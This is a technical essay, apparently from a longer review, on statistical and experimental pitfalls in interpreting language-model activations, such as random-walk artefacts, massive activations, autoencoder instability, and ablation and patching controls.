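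3. The inverse of the matrix with these entries has 2 on its diagonal and −1 on either side of it, apart from one corner. Multiplying a sequence by this inverse gives its second difference, 2x(t) − x(t−1) − x(t+1).
4. Taking the second difference of a cosine wave only rescales it:

2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t−1)) − cos(θ(t+1)) = 2(1 − cos θ)cos(θt).

The components are therefore cosine waves, with θ = πk/n for the k-th. Inverting the scale factor gives a variance proportional to 1/(2(1 − cos(πk/n))), which is close to n²/(π²k²) for a long walk. Dividing by the total gives the share of each component:

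share(k) = 6/(π²k²).

Centring removes the constant part of the path and leaves the waves. The first wave changes steadily in one direction over the walk, and the second reverses and returns to where it started. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which a reader could easily mistake for a turning point in the data.

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely. The steps can have any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. If they also share a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others still behave like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were studying how a network's weights move during training. Earlier work had found that two components contained most of the variance in this movement. In the networks that Antognini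 and Sohl-Dickstein trained, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

### From steps to layers

The residual stream is also a running sum, over layers instead of steps. The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* calls a random walk the null hypothesis for ordered data with memory, and mentions plots of a transformer's activations from layer to layer. Neither source derives the loadings of an activation tensor, so the rest of this argument is an inference from the mathematics.

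With 32 layers, the first component of a random walk accounts for 60.9% of the variance, almost exactly the limiting value. Analysts often fit CP and Tucker models without centring, in which case the first component accounts for 81% of the sum of squares and the second for 9%. The first profile then rises with depth and levels off towards the last layer. A higher-order SVD would return these profiles for any set of prompts, because its layer vectors depend only on the inner products between layers.

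Components without real structure are easier to detect with CP. If all the updates were random, its first factor would have nearly the same smooth layer profile, but with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 hidden units it would fit only about 0.2% of the sum of squares, which is poor enough to reveal the lack of structure. In a trained network, however, the updates share patterns across prompts, so a factor can fit well even if the shape of its layer profile comes from the running sum.

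The random walk assumes independent steps of equal size, which real layers don't take. Late updates may be larger than early ones or cancel them, which changes each component's share and the exact shape of its wave. The random walk is still a useful baseline because it shows that a smooth rise over depth is weak evidence that the network builds up a task representation gradually. Factoring what each layer adds, as suggested earlier, removes the running sum. In the random walk, the 32 additions are perpendicular and equally long, so each component takes about 3% of the sum of squares and no smooth profile stands out. If a real profile is still smooth when factored this way, neighbouring layers are probably adding similar things.

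### Waves from smooth data

Running sums are only one source of smoothness. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's finding from the same year that PCA returns oscillating components for data that are merely smooth in time or space. The components oscillate because the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are waves when the correlation between two positions depends only on the distance between them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar connection between PCA and Fourier analysis for physical systems that look the same at every position.

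One example is smooth noise at four positions in a ring. The noise at each position has a variance of one, a correlation of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours, and no correlation with the position opposite. The first principal component is constant around the ring and accounts for half the variance. The next two are waves that each complete one full cycle around the ring and account for a quarter of the variance, although nothing in the noise oscillates.

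Shinn found the same effect when one brief signal occurs at different times in different recordings. Similarly, if a pattern in a language model appears at one word per prompt and that word's position varies, PCA over token positions would tend to return waves instead of the pattern. Dyer and Kording add that more specialised methods can have the same problem. For example, jPCA, which neuroscientists use to look for rotating activity, can find rotations in data that have none.

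### A few very large activations

Many transformers produce enormous values in a few hidden units at a few token positions, often the first. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of their meaning. Massive activations are rare, but they can dominate a decomposition. Suppose one token in 200 has a value of 1,000 in one hidden unit, and all other tokens have a value of zero in that unit. The unit's variance is 1,000² × 1/200 × 199/200 = 4,975. If the variances of all the other units add up to 150, this unit accounts for 97% of the total variance.

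*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested. This makes explained variance nearly useless as a measure of fit. If the first component has a share w of the variance and the fit reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

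These figures come from centred activations, so subtracting the mean does not solve the problem. Leaving out the first token reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The share also depends on depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer. A tensor of these layers could therefore contain one very large factor that shrinks at the last layer, which might be mistaken for a stage of processing.

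The network uses the massive-activation component, but the component need not be related to any task. Averaging over tokens makes it particularly misleading. If only the first token has the massive activation, its contribution to the average is inversely proportional to prompt length. A factor that captures it would load twice as heavily on 20-token prompts as on 40-token ones and separate any two tasks whose prompts differ in length.

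Subtracting the mean over prompts, separately for each layer and hidden unit, is a remedy that preserves the CP form, because it only shifts the prompt vectors. Subtracting one overall mean from every entry usually doesn't preserve it, because this adds a factor with equal loadings everywhere. Projecting out the first principal component preserves the CP form, but also removes whatever part of a task direction lies along that component.

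Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. The transformation is invertible, so an exact CP factor remains an exact factor, and the analyst can map its hidden-unit vector back. But whitening gives directions that are mostly noise as much weight as the rest. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the first component by 39%, about as much as handling that component separately did, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

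### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

The bias from picking the most specific of many factors, described earlier, grows when the factors come from many layers. A decomposition with 20 factors at each of 32 layers gives 640 sets of prompt loadings. If these are independent of each other and unrelated to the task, the best will typically have a correlation of about 0.33 with the labels of 100 prompts. A standard test that ignores the selection would give it a p-value of about 0.001. The actual bias is smaller because loadings from neighbouring layers resemble each other. However, choosing the rank, preprocessing or threshold by the same criterion increases it.

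Researchers call this mistake circular selection. A CP factor chosen on one set of prompts can be tested on another by fixing the chosen hidden-unit and layer vectors, estimating the new prompts' loadings by least squares, and comparing only those loadings with the labels. Refitting the model on the new prompts and picking the best factor again would repeat the mistake.

The two sets also need to be properly separate. If a researcher splits tokens at random, tokens from the same sentence end up in both sets. Delisle and Tan avoided this by assigning whole Wikipedia articles to sets, with one for ranking features and others for writing and testing their descriptions. For task prompts, the safest split keeps all prompts that share an item or template in the same set.

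### Shuffled labels and surrogate data

Shuffling the task labels shows how strong an association chance would produce. The researcher assigns the labels to prompts at random, repeats every step that used them, including the choice of factor, and records the best specificity index. If 4 of 999 shuffles give an index at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. When every item appears in every task, the researcher should shuffle the labels within each item.

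Shuffling the labels detects chance and circular selection but not confounded prompts. If only the translation prompts contain French words, a factor that tracks either the French words or the task will match the real labels better than the shuffled ones. Shuffling also doesn't test the decomposition itself, because an unsupervised fit doesn't use the labels.

Surrogate data do test it. Elsayed and Cunningham developed a widely used method for neural recordings in 2017, called tensor maximum entropy. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people with paralysis* explains the reason for it: in data with many dimensions, patterns such as rotations can turn up by chance, so a pattern should be stronger in the real data than in artificial data with the same means and correlations. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gives the formulas.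 Applied to an activation tensor, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract a mean tensor so that the average for every prompt, every layer and every hidden unit is zero.
2. Compute a covariance matrix for each mode by summing over the other two. For layers k and l, the entry is the sum of T(i, j, k)T(i, j, l) over all prompts i and hidden units j.
3. Find the probability distribution that has these means and covariances on average and otherwise has the highest possible entropy, which means that it adds as little other structure as possible.
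4. Draw many artificial tensors from this distribution and run the same decomposition on each.

The user can also keep the covariance of only one or two modes. Surrogates that keep only the layer covariance show what smoothness over depth produces by itself. Surrogates that keep all three covariances match the activations in their smooth layer profiles and in the spread of variance in each mode, so a finding that depends on one mode alone, such as the effective rank of the layers, will look the same in the surrogates and the activations. The surrogates lack the coordination between modes that a CP model describes.

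Suppose an activation tensor consists of ten equally strong factors, perpendicular to each other in every mode. A ten-factor CP model fits it perfectly. In the surrogates, the ten directions in each mode can combine freely, so the variance spreads evenly over 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Ten CP factors have only 280 free parameters to fit these 1,000 values, so the fit will be much worse. Such a large gap between the two fits would be good evidence of structure shared by all three modes.

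The size of the data limits what a comparison with surrogates can detect. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found significant rotations in neural activity, but they were no longer significant when it used fewer neurons to match its smaller sets of muscle and movement signals. A null result from 20 compressed hidden-unit dimensions could also be due to the compression.

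Even if a CP model fits real activations better than surrogates, the difference could be due only to a few outliers. The maximum-entropy distribution under these constraints is normal, so the surrogates rarely contain values as extreme as massive activations. It therefore makes sense to deal with the outliers first. The comparison also can't exclude confounds, because a factor that tracks French words coordinates prompts, layers and hidden units just as a translation factor would.

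### Untrained networks

Randomising a network's weights removes everything it learned but leaves its architecture and the input text unchanged. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to several randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with normally distributed random numbers of the same mean and variance. A second version kept the trained token embeddings, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

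A language model described what each of 100 latents per autoencoder responded to, then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in new examples were tokens that activated the latent. In many settings, especially with larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The control with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance.

One possible explanation is that text already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. If an input is x = Dz + noise, where z has only a few non-zero entries, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

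Wx = WDz + W·noise,

which is still a sparse combination of fixed directions. An autoencoder can find a direction for "dog" in such a network because the word has its own embedding. Heap and colleagues also consider the possibility that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs, and their toy experiments give some support to both explanations.

Heap and colleagues also computed the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, and this measure did separate trained networks from random ones. The entropy is low when a latent responds to only one or two tokens. In trained models it rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. Two earlier studies that they cite, one on one-layer transformers and the other on models of chess games, also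 found clear differences between trained and random networks. The 2025 result is therefore a criticism of the score, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing specific to trained models.

A follow-up randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

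| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute of the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions were only partly random. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, and an autoencoder with a frozen decoder still learns when to activate each latent. Even so, the small differences show that these measures are poor tests of whether the learned directions are correct.

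Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could compare the directions an autoencoder learned with the true ones. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered 43%. TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common, so recovery depends heavily on both the method and the data.

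A researcher could easily apply the same control to tensor factors by running the task prompts through a randomised copy of the model, fitting the same decomposition and comparing the specificity indices. If a factor in the random copy separates translation from copying equally well, the words and format of the prompts are enough to explain the separation. This would be a good test of the early-layer separation that Kadali and Papalexakis found between adversarial and ordinary prompts. Even with this control, a clearer separation in the trained model could come from better recognition of words rather than from anything the model does to perform the task.

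### Measuring stability

A factor is stable if a repeat of the analysis, with some change that should not matter, returns nearly the same factor. The change could be a different sample of prompts, a different random start, or one factor more or fewer in the model. To compare factor r in one fit with factor s in another, multiply the cosines of the angles between their vectors:

m(r, s) = cos(a_r, a′_s) · cos(b_r, b′_s) · cos(c_r, c′_s).

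If the three cosines are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99, the score is their product, about 0.85. Reversing the signs of two vectors in a factor doesn't change the score. A split-half test fits separate models to two halves of the prompts, so the prompt vectors cover different prompts and can't be compared. The score is then the absolute value of the product of the other two cosines, because a sign change in the omitted prompt vector could cancel a negative product.

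Because factors can come in any order, they must be matched before their scores can be averaged. Suppose two fits with three factors each give these scores:

| | Factor 1, second fit | Factor 2, second fit | Factor 3, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor A, first fit | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Factor B, first fit | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Factor C, first fit | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Taking the best score in each row gives an average of 0.90 but uses factor 1 twice. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total score, which pairs A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3, for an average of 0.70. This average is lower because the first fit has two similar factors where the second has one.

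Even unrelated factors can have high cosines in some modes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, but in the earlier example, the profiles of the patterns added at layers 3 and 5 have a cosine of 0.97. An average over all modes can hide this difference, so it is better to report each mode separately and compare the scores with those from surrogate data.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

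Most evidence on the stability of components in language models comes from sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart when matched by encoder vectors and by decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Autoencoders with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and those with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

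Training more autoencoders reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one autoencoder. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a latent with a clear description may not appear again under another seed. Overlap between dictionaries fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the size of the latents were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of the features a model uses.

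Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable latents affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable ones were removed to allow for their lower activity. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words and punctuation.

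The unstable latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs, which suggests that each run produced different axes for the same region, as in the rotation problem. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because some overlap is expected by chance. The effective rank of the unstable directions was about 60% of the number of hidden units, and a random vector would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size.

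Delisle and Tan found the opposite pattern among the most important latents. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set it to zero. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important latents failed to reappear in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Over the whole dictionary, importance and stability were weakly positively correlated, so the two studies are compatible. The exceptions are about 1% of latents, which together reconstruct the massive activations.

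A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. If the dominant direction is (1, 0), one run can produce (2, 0) by adding the latents (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and another by adding (1, 2) and (1, −2). In both runs, the second coordinates cancel. Removing one latent leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the latent look important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of these latents outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models.

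In the affected models, handling the dominant component separately raised the share of top latents that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, a penalty on large latents raised this share from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity. The original training objective did not favour any one of many equally good decompositions.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a check that needs less compute. Six statistics from a single run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activity alone. Some conclusions from a decomposition can still hold when its latents are unstable. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, matched latents from different autoencoder seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but a measure of how few latents account for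 most of the causal effect was stable across separately trained networks.

### Stable artefacts

Agreement can come from the experimental setup. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same random seed, which probably explains why another study could match latents so well between neighbouring layers. Similarly, *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of archetypal autoencoders, a type designed for stability, came from a shared initialisation and not from their design.

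Many artefacts recur even with independent seeds and new prompts. Two sets of random walks that share no steps would have nearly identical layer profiles, because the profiles depend only on the running sum. In some of Delisle and Tan's models, a latent that pointed almost exactly along the massive-activation direction appeared in every run. A factor that responds to the word "Translate" would recur across any number of random starts and any split of prompts that all begin with that word.

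| Source of the component | New random start | New prompts of the same kind | A way to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor local optimum | Usually changes | Usually changes | Many random starts |
| Chance match with the labels | Recurs | Disappears | Shuffled labels |
| Running sum over layers | Recurs | Recurs | Factoring what each layer adds |
| Massive activations | Recurs | Recurs | Removing the affected tokens or direction |
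| Words found in only one task | Recurs | Recurs | New templates with the same words in every task |

Stability is therefore good evidence against the first two explanations and almost none against the other three. The most useful repeat changes whatever the researcher suspects is causing the factor. For example, if a factor found with "Translate this word" also appears with "What is this word in French?", but not when the model copies either sentence, that result is more informative than another hundred runs with different random seeds.

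## Tests that intervene on the network

A factor can pass every check in the previous section and still have no effect on the model's answers. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### Four ways to change an activation

Let U be a matrix whose orthonormal columns span the subspace being tested. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects an activation x onto that subspace, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, projects x onto the subspace's orthogonal complement. Let μ be a reference activation, usually a mean over many prompts, and let x′ be the activation from a different prompt at the same layer and token position.

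| Intervention | New activation | What a change (or, for keep-only, no change) in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, or ablation | μ + (I − P)(x − μ) | The task needs the subspace |
| Keep-only projection | μ + P(x − μ) | The subspace is enough for the task |
| Patching | x + P(x′ − x) | The subspace is enough to switch the answer from one prompt's to the other's |
| Steering | x + αv | The direction v can influence the output |

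Removal tests whether the subspace is necessary, and keep-only projection tests whether it is sufficient. Patching tests a narrower kind of sufficiency. Suppose one prompt asks for French and another asks for German. If copying the activations within the subspace from the German run into the French run turns the answer German, the subspace is enough to set the output language. Steering gives the weakest evidence of the four, because a direction may affect the output only at strengths that never occur on real text. To show specificity, the last of the four claims about a translation factor, the researcher must repeat the intervention on other tasks.

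The choice of μ matters. If values along some direction range from 9 to 11 across prompts, with a mean of 10, setting each value to the mean changes it by at most 1. Setting it to zero changes it by about 10 and gives the later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

If removing a subspace has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. The same information may be available elsewhere, as it was when Punglia and colleagues removed 100 language directions and a retrained classifier still identified the language. Backup components can also take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that some parts of a language model become active on a task only after an ablation.

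Orthogonal projection causes a further problem with CP factors, whose directions need not be perpendicular. In the toy network with copying along (1, 0) and translation along (1, 1), a prompt that uses only copying, at strength 2, has activation (2, 0). Projecting out the translation direction leaves (1, −1), which equals copying at strength 2 plus translation at strength −1, so the edit has added a translation signal that the prompt did not have. It is safer to measure the factor's strength with its decoder, here (0, 1), and subtract that multiple of its encoder, (1, 1). The measured strength for the copying prompt is 0, so its activation does not change.

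### Controls

Almost any large enough edit damages a model, so the effect of removing a subspace has to be compared with that of removing something else. The usual control is a random subspace of the same dimension. On average, a random subspace of 10 dimensions out of 4,096 contains only 0.24% of the variance, whereas ten factors chosen for explaining variance might contain half of it. Removing the random subspace is then a much smaller edit, so we learn little if it does no harm.

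A second set of random subspaces should therefore remove about as much variance as the subspace under test. One way to build them is to draw random combinations of the leading principal components, make them perpendicular to U, and keep those with close to the right variance. If massive activations put 99% of the variance in one direction, a control vector with a cosine of only 0.1 to that direction has about 1% of the total variance, as much as all the other directions together. The researcher should exclude that direction before matching, or the control will remove part of something that every task may need.

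The other tasks in a specificity test should use the same response format as the main one, and the intact model must be able to do them, because a score that starts near chance can't get noticeably worse. Held-out prompts, with new templates as well as new words, matter most when the researcher has trained the subspace to produce a given behaviour.

### Minimal viable subspaces

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, a paper dated 29 September 2026, looked for the smallest subspace that supports logical inference. They call the lowest-rank subspace that preserves a task, when the model loses everything outside it at that layer, a minimal viable subspace. They studied Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and 4,096 hidden units, and Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers and 3,840, at 15 depths each. The search at one layer works as follows:

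1. Compute μ, the mean activation over all token positions of a neutral text that appears in none of the tasks.
2. Choose a rank k and start from a random k-dimensional subspace within the 2,048 leading principal components.
3. Apply the keep-only projection at every token position and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified model, and adjust U to reduce the difference. Repeat this for 1,600 steps with 16 prompts each.
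5. Repeat the search at other ranks and see which subspaces preserve accuracy on held-out prompts.

The measure of difference in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the original probability of a token, q is its probability after the projection, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. The training needs no correct answers, because its target is whatever the original model would have said, mistakes included.

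Unlike PCA and the tensor decompositions described earlier, which aim to reproduce the activations, this search chooses directions that reproduce the model's behaviour. The resulting directions can differ greatly. In Qwen3-8B, a single hidden unit accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, yet the successful subspaces in later layers overlap with it no more than expected by chance. Kean and Boix-Adsera leave open whether a well-chosen subset of principal components would do as well as the trained subspace.

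That hidden unit also interfered with the search. Between layers 6 and 14, the optimiser stalled at a divergence of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, as would be expected if the original model were certain of one of two answers and the restricted model gave each a probability of one half. When Kean and Boix-Adsera forced the subspace at layer 6 to include the two largest coordinates, the divergence fell from 0.67 to 0.0034. Failure at a given rank therefore doesn't show that the rank is too low, and the smallest rank found is only an upper bound on the rank needed. Keeping only a few tensor factors could cause the same problem, since discarding a massive activation may break the model whatever those factors contain.

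The task was to answer 1 if a conclusion followed from two premises and 2 if it did not. Each item used one of four forms of argument about a rule such as "if the cube is little, it is yellow". Two forms are valid, such as inferring "yellow" from "little", and two are fallacies, such as inferring "little" from "yellow". Crossing the forms with different contents, templates and vocabularies, and with rules that included a negation, gave 10,720 items. Three held-out sets of 256 items each tested new content, three new families of templates, and made-up words in place of English ones.

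The rank needed to preserve performance fell with depth. The main results come from a rank-two subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-one subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Accuracies in the first row are means over the two models.

| Test | Intact | Subspace removed | Only subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three held-out sets | 97–99% | 50–51% | 96–99% |
| Facts, word memory, cognitive control, arithmetic | Well above chance | Unchanged | At or below chance |
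| Predictions on ordinary text | – | Almost unchanged | Very different |

The removal column is the stronger evidence, because Kean and Boix-Adsera trained the subspace only to preserve behaviour when kept, then removed it without further training. Performance on the logic task fell to chance, but the model could still do the other tasks, including a two-option version of the factual test MMLU that also used the labels 1 and 2. So at these layers the subspace isn't simply what the model uses to choose between two digits.

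The failure of the other tasks in the last column is less informative, because a projection onto one or two dimensions discards nearly all information about the prompt. A subspace fitted to any one task would probably fail on most others. At later layers, where the answer to a task may already be available in a compact form, the logic subspace begins to support other tasks too. In Qwen3-8B, it supported distinguishing sentences from nonsense starting at layer 26, and word recall starting at layer 30. By the last layer tested, it had become an output channel. Removing it reduced accuracy on the 1/2 version of MMLU to zero but did not affect accuracy on the same questions labelled A and B.

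Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the subspace as machinery for logical inference, which is a stronger claim than these interventions support. All layers before the edited one run normally, so the model may already have computed whether the argument is valid by then. A subspace that only stored the result would pass both tests, because keeping it would preserve the answer and removing it would reduce accuracy to chance. This is quite plausible in Qwen3-8B, where linear classifiers could identify validity almost perfectly by layer 21, and valid and invalid arguments form separable groups within the subspace at layer 22. Gemma's activations instead cluster by form of argument, so its later layers may still have to determine validity.

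A useful test would be a task that asks whether something other than an argument is valid, such as a date or a chess move. If removing the subspace also ruined those judgements, that would mean the subspace carries a general verdict. Removal and keep-only projection both affected a multi-step deduction task. This fits either reading, because the task involves logic and also asks whether a statement is true.

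That task also illustrates how much a control can depend on its details. In an early version, every false statement used a category absent from the premises. Answering "true" whenever the category appeared was right on all 800 items, and Qwen3-8B scored 99.8%. After Kean and Boix-Adsera removed the shortcut, it scored 73.6% and Gemma-4-12B 98.9%. A loss of ten points would now cost Qwen 42% of its margin above chance but Gemma only 20%. To allow for this, they measure recovery as

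(accuracy after the edit − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance).

The study has no control that removes a random subspace, although it would be surprising if removing two random dimensions out of 4,096 reduced accuracy on logic to chance. More importantly, the search fitted subspaces only for logic, so the study doesn't measure how much the subspaces of different tasks overlap. The case for separate subspaces would be much stronger if removing a subspace fitted for word recall made the model fail at recall but not at logic.

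### Singular directions inside heads and MLPs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply a similar objective to directions that come from the model's weights. They took an SVD of the weight matrices in every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 Small and gave each singular direction an adjustable mask between 0 and 1. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, and for those inside the MLPs, direction k contributes

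(mₖx + (1 − mₖ)x′) σₖuₖvₖᵀ,

where x is the activation on the real prompt and x′ the activation on a corrupted one. A mask of 1 keeps the direction's real input and a mask of 0 patches in the corrupted input. The matrices that determine where a head attends are an exception, and there a mask of 0 simply removes the direction. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original output plus a penalty on the sum of the masks, which favours keeping few directions.

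The main task was indirect object identification. Given an incomplete sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", the model should predict "Anna". The other two tasks were choosing the right pronoun for a named person and completing a range of years so that the second year is later than the first.

| Task | Directions masked out | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
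| Indirect object | 91.3% | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 75% / 77% | 86% |
| Later year | 95.2% | – | 33% |

A small share of the directions is therefore nearly sufficient for choosing pronouns and somewhat less so for indirect objects. Exact match presumably counts the prompts whose top prediction is unchanged. The low score on years is harder to interpret because many years are valid answers. Ahmad and colleagues say the learned selection preserved the output much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values, but they give no figures.

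One attention head, which earlier work had described as copying names, contained directions that responded to different tokens. One direction separated names from verbs, with average scores of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for verbs. Another responded to names in general, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the prompt. These descriptions are based on the tokens that activate each direction, so they don't show that the network uses the directions. The first-token direction also recurred in other heads and tasks, as expected from the attention sinks discussed earlier.

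In the pronoun experiment, Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that push the output towards "he" or "she", replaced their strengths with the average for prompts of the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. Without scaling, this change flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the change raised these shares to 100% and 67% respectively, and multiplying it by five brought both to 100%.

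Only the results at natural strength are close to what the network does on real prompts. At that strength, the average lead of "she" over "he" on feminine prompts fell from 2.84 logits to 1.01, so about a third of the preference must come from elsewhere. The perfect flip rates are evidence that the directions can steer the pronoun. At 20 times natural strength, the average lead of "he" on masculine prompts fell from +2.5 to −42 logits, far outside the range of the unedited predictions.

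A direction with a large singular value and an obvious meaning can also be useless for the task. The direction with the largest listed singular value in this experiment (22.1) pushed towards "her" and "herself", but its average strength was almost the same on masculine prompts (0.76) as on feminine ones (0.77), and its mask was close to zero. Someone choosing directions by singular value and associated words would have picked it first.

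Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate set of masks for each task but did not test one task's masks on another, so their results don't show that the masks are task-specific. Their directions are also perpendicular within each matrix, but the network's functions need not be. They acknowledge that masks on fixed singular vectors may therefore be too restrictive.

### A patch through an unused route

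Patching can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues show how this happens by combining two perpendicular axes. The axis e₁ varies between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The axis e₂ could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Now patch along the equal mixture

v = (e₁ + e₂)/√2.

Suppose the source activation exceeds the target by 2 along e₁ and by nothing along e₂. The difference between their projections on v is 2/√2 = √2, so the patch adds

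√2 · v = e₁ + e₂

to the target. It moves e₂ by 1, although e₂ was the same in both prompts. The shift along e₁ has no effect, and the shift along e₂ changes the output through a route that was inactive in both runs. Patching along either axis alone would have changed nothing.

For example, a small network turns an input x into three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so it returns x, and the signal passes through the third unit. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), which leaves the third unit unchanged, but the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

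Each of the other interventions also gives the same output for both directions. With a reference of zero and an input of 1, keeping only the third unit gives (0, 0, 1) and keeping only the mixed direction gives (½, ½, 0), and both produce an output of 1. Removing the third unit gives an output of 0, as does removing the mixed direction, which leaves (½, −½, 1). A direction can therefore pass both necessity and sufficiency tests without lying on the route the signal normally takes.

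This is mainly a danger for methods that choose a direction by its effect on the output, because they can select e₂. Including an axis along which the activations never vary does not help a method explain variance. PCA on the toy network's hidden units would return (1, 0, 1)/√2. Half of that vector's squared length is in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, but none is in the dormant second unit.

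Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that GPT-2 Small uses to represent which of the two names in an indirect-object sentence comes first. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it produces the desired output, and tested the direction they found on new names, objects, places and templates. They searched once in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output, and an axis like e₁ could lie among them.

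They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original preference. A value above 100% means the preference reverses on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

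The residual-stream direction has a similar effect in all three tests. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that can't influence the output is removed. Replacing the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the trained patch must have worked by separating values that normally occur together.

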